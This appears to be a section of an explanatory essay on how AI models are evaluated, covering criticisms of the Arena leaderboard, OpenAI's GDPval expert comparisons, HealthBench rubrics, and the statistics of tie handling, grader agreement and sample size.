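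In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the researchers and promised improvements, but disputed some of their facts. It put the share of open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%. Most of that disagreement seems to be about definitions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for a total of 38.6%.

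Arena has since acted on part of the criticism. In July 2025 it announced an improved method for giving rare comparisons more weight. Since September 2025 it has marked the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. These votes remove the part of a chosen variant's score that was due to luck. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to limit private variants, for example to three at a time, and publish every score, but the current rules still let developers test several variants and see the results privately.

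### Agreement with automated benchmarks

Some automated benchmarks rank models in almost exactly the same order as Arena. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% for ArenaHard. Some of this agreement is expected, because ArenaHard takes its prompts from Arena and uses a judge model whose verdicts resemble people's. The correlation does little to show whether either ranking measures correctness.

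Tests of knowledge and reasoning agree less well with votes, as the released Maverick's results and Scale AI's September 2025 ranking suggest. In Scale AI's ranking, Claude Sonnet 4 had an adjusted score of 1075 without extended reasoning and 1033 with it, and Claude Opus 4.1 had 1094 without it and 1067 with it. The reasoning versions won more often on difficult prompts, but those were uncommon. Only 4.0% of all prompts were reasoning tasks and 12.4% were coding. A benchmark of hard problems would have ranked the versions by their performance on a small part of these users' requests.

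## Blind comparison by experts: GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in September 2025, gives models tasks that take a professional hours. People from the same profession then compare the result with a human expert's work. The score still measures preference, because it counts how often these experts like the model's work at least as much. But they are far more likely to notice a mistake than voters in public rankings, who can decide in seconds and sometimes know little about the subject.

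### Tasks, authors and judges

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, the paper selected the occupations with the highest total pay among those where at least 60% of the work was digital. GPT-4o classified the work as digital or not, using a US Labor Department database of what each job involves.

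Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks, each consisting of a request and the author's own finished work. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must turn notes and screenshots into a formatted guide to handling reservations. At least three reviewers checked each task. The published results come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, with a median completion time of five hours.

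Other professionals from the same occupation graded the submissions. They saw the request, any attached files, and two or more unlabeled submissions, which they ranked, giving written reasons. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Unlike Wen and colleagues' timed evaluators or InstructGPT's held-out labelers, these graders had both time and expertise, which removes two common reasons for missing an error.

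Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because AI's effects are so uneven across the economy. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and cybersecurity, which suits someone tracking what the most expensive models are used for. GDPval's broader selection is more useful for finding out whether a model's work satisfies professionals in general.

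### Blinding, ties and agreement

According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), graders did not know which work came from a model, but they could sometimes have guessed. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style. They acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Such clues could influence a grader who distrusts or admires AI. Asking graders to guess the source of each piece would show how well the blinding worked.

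Graders could rate the model's work as better than the human's, as good, or worse, and OpenAI's headline figure adds the first two together. If $W$ is the share of wins and $T$ the share of ties, two equally good workers would each score

$$W + T = \frac{1 - T}{2} + T = \frac{1 + T}{2}$$

If 20% of comparisons are ties and quality is equal, the model wins 40%, so it wins or ties 60%. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues put parity at 50% in their 2026 poster on *GDPval*, which is correct only if there are no ties. Counting each tie as half a win would keep parity at 50% however often ties occur.

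The researchers measured agreement by scoring each verdict 1 if it favored the model, 0.5 if it was a tie and 0 if it favored the human, then subtracting the difference between two verdicts from 1. Agreement between two experts grading the same work averaged 71%. Agreement between the experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5 was 66%.

That gap is larger than it looks because some agreement happens by chance. If a model wins 35% of the time and nobody declares a tie, two people guessing in those proportions will agree 54.5% of the time. Agreement between experts would then be 16.5 points above chance, and the automated grader's agreement with experts would be 11.5 points above, almost a third less. The grader also agreed with experts less often on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which is consistent with earlier evidence that models favor their own output. OpenAI offers the grader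 as a cheaper alternative to human experts but still recommends using experts.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the first round, the researchers tested seven models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders rated its work at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. (The paper also describes this as "just over half", but it is just under half.) Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

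Seven months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported much higher scores.

| Model | Wins or ties against human experts, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Human experts' work beat GPT-5.5's in 15.1% of comparisons, so graders preferred the model's work overall unless they declared ties very often. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether experts or the automated grader produced these figures. If it was the automated grader, the lead of less than five points over Claude would be hard to interpret, because that grader may favor OpenAI's models. The rise from 47.6% is so large that such a bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

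OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, instead gives results from GDPval-AA, a version by the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models on the same chess-style rating scale as Arena. Claude Fable 5 had 1,760 points and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748, which corresponds to a 52% win rate for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 had 1,494, so GPT-5.6 Sol should beat it about 81% of the time. Such ratings can still distinguish between models after most of them outscore people, but they don't show whether any of the work is good enough to use. GDPval-AA was part of Artificial Analysis' main index in April 2026, but the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it among the additional evaluations.

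Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six current models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. The result covers a single employer, whose standard may be higher than that of GDPval's experts, but it is still a reason not to read 84.9% as the share of jobs a model can take over.

GDPval tasks are also easier than real work because the prompt contains everything the model needs. Employees often have to find out what the client wants and revise a draft after comments. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to find data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context.

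### Formatting and severe errors

Experts also notice presentation, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. The researchers wrote a general prompt telling the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before finishing. With this prompt, the squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

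At least part of the original deficit was therefore an elicitation failure rather than a metric mismatch, because a client who receives a report full of black squares has good reason to complain. Unlike bold text in a chat answer, a document's layout is part of what the client pays for. But an attractive layout could also make a grader more lenient about a wrong figure. Researchers could separate these effects by showing some graders both pieces of work in the same template and others the original formatting.

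Another weakness of win rates is that they count a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. In about 3% of the ratings, the expert called the work "catastrophic", meaning that using it could do serious harm, for example through a wrong diagnosis. In another 26% or so, the expert called it unfit for use. In 23%, the expert thought it was better than the human's after all, and in most of the rest, the expert called it acceptable but weaker.

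If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, catastrophic work made up about 1.8% of its output. If each such case cost a company $20,000, the expected cost would be about $366 per task, slightly more than the $361 that the researchers estimate for having a professional do the average task. Even a free and instant model would then fall just short of breaking even, unless someone caught the errors. Professionals make severe errors too, so a fair comparison would rate their work on the same scale.

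Detecting changes in rare errors also requires a much larger test. Researchers would need about 2,600 pieces of work from each version of a model to have a reasonable chance of detecting a fall in the rate of catastrophic errors from 1.8% to 0.9%.

### Criteria written in advance

A rubric, or list of scoring criteria, can give severe errors more weight. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians wrote criteria for answers in 5,000 health conversations, and a judge model checks which criteria each answer meets. An answer gains points for good content and loses points for harmful content, and its score is the total divided by the maximum possible.

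Suppose an answer can earn eight points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and five for asking about medication, but loses six for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that recommends both the ambulance and the dangerous dose, without asking about medication, scores 2 out of 13, or 15%. It might still win a paired comparison if the other answer was worse or the grader overlooked the dose.

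The judge model's task is also easier than that of GDPval's automated grader, because deciding whether an answer mentions an ambulance takes less expertise than deciding which of two business plans is better. However, a rubric gives no credit for a useful point that the physicians did not think of, and a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion.

OpenAI adjusts for length in its newer test, HealthBench Professional. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 63.4% for that model, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 58.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, so an OpenAI model was judging OpenAI's products against a competitor's. Physicians would need to grade a sample of answers from each company's models to show that GPT-6 Astra's 2.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5 does not come from the choice of grader.

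### Whether the work helps anyone

Neither design measures what happens after someone receives the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the benefit with a calculation. A professional asks the model for the work, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

$$M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the time for the review, $H$ the time a person needs for the task and $w$ the model's win rate. For GPT-5, $M$ was about 4.5 minutes, $R$ was 109, $H$ was 404 and $w$ was 0.39, which gives 360 minutes. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as a person, but with the review and the repairs, the professional would work only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the professional would be slower than without any model.

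The calculation could understate or overstate the savings. Work that narrowly loses to an expert's may need only small corrections, so using it would save more time than the formula allows. The formula also assumes that the reviewer always recognizes bad work, and it leaves out the damage from a catastrophic mistake.

Only a trial can measure the actual effect of AI assistance, and people's impressions are a poor substitute. In 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI use. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools were from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The developers' mistake is more relevant here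 because it shows that experts can be wrong even about whether an assistant helped or hindered them.

A similar trial for GDPval would randomly assign professionals to do each task with or without a model, record the time, and have blinded graders compare the finished work. The recorded time would include checking and correcting the model's output, and the comparison would reflect any errors the professional missed.

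Usage data is weaker evidence. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examined whether business departments used the company's most capable models more when GDPval scores for their kind of work improved. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports. With so few departments, the 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.69, so there may be no relation. People can also use a model more without getting better results from it.

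### How many comparisons a test needs

A small preference test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose a new version of a model truly wins 55% of comparisons with the old one. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this (the test's power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. The number of independent comparisons needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 783$$

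The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. The 0.05 is the difference between 55% and 50%. Halving that difference would roughly quadruple the number of comparisons needed.

Comparisons are independent only if each uses a different prompt. Several verdicts on one prompt tend to agree, because one version may simply be better at that task, so each extra verdict adds less information. With $m$ judgments per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of

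$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

For five judgments and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the researcher needs about 1,720 judgments. A correlation of 0.3 is realistic, since 71% agreement between experts implies a correlation of about 0.36 in the earlier example of a model that wins 35% of the time without ties. The table shows how the required number of judgments grows at a correlation of 0.3.

| Judgments per prompt | Factor | Prompts needed | Judgments needed |
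|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 783 | 783 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 418 | 1,254 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 345 | 1,725 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 296 | 2,664 |

GDPval's first round had nine judgments per prompt for each model, from three graders for each of three attempts. At this correlation, the 1,980 judgments per model are equivalent to about 580 independent ones, with a margin of error of about four points either way. Adding graders would not be enough to detect a 55% win rate reliably, because even with an unlimited number, 220 prompts are equivalent to at most 220/0.3, or 733, independent comparisons.

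Money is therefore better spent on judgments of new prompts than on more judgments of the old ones. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's review costs $86, so 1,725 judgments would cost about $148,000 and 783 would cost about $67,000, though writing the additional prompts would use up some of the savings. Judgments by the same grader can also be correlated, so researchers should spread the work over many graders and account for the correlation in the analysis.

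### Isolating preference training

GDPval compares finished products, which differ in pretraining, tools and settings as well as in preference training. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, and its performance improved. The company described this only as incremental training, so the result does not show what preference training contributes.

To find that out, researchers would need the same model before and after preference training, the same prompts, and graders who do not know which version produced which work. Both versions should have the same tools, the same number of attempts, and a prompt that suits them, since an instruction to check the formatting alone raised GPT-5's score by five points. The researchers would also need a control model given the same amount of other training.

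The graders should directly compare the versions of the model from before and after preference training. Suppose the earlier version is exactly as good as the human experts, and the later version beats it 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the later version will also beat the experts 55% of the time. A direct comparison needs 783 independent judgments to detect this difference. Comparing each version with the experts and subtracting the results needs about 1,565 judgments per version, four times as many in total.

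Blinding is harder here than in a comparison between companies, because preference training changes style, and a grader who has seen a few examples may learn to tell the versions apart. A common template and random ordering would remove some clues. Graders should also record factual errors and their severity before saying which work they prefer. If the later version wins more often but makes as many errors as the earlier one, researchers can look for the reason in its presentation. To claim that preference training did no harm, they need an equivalence test with a margin chosen before grading starts.
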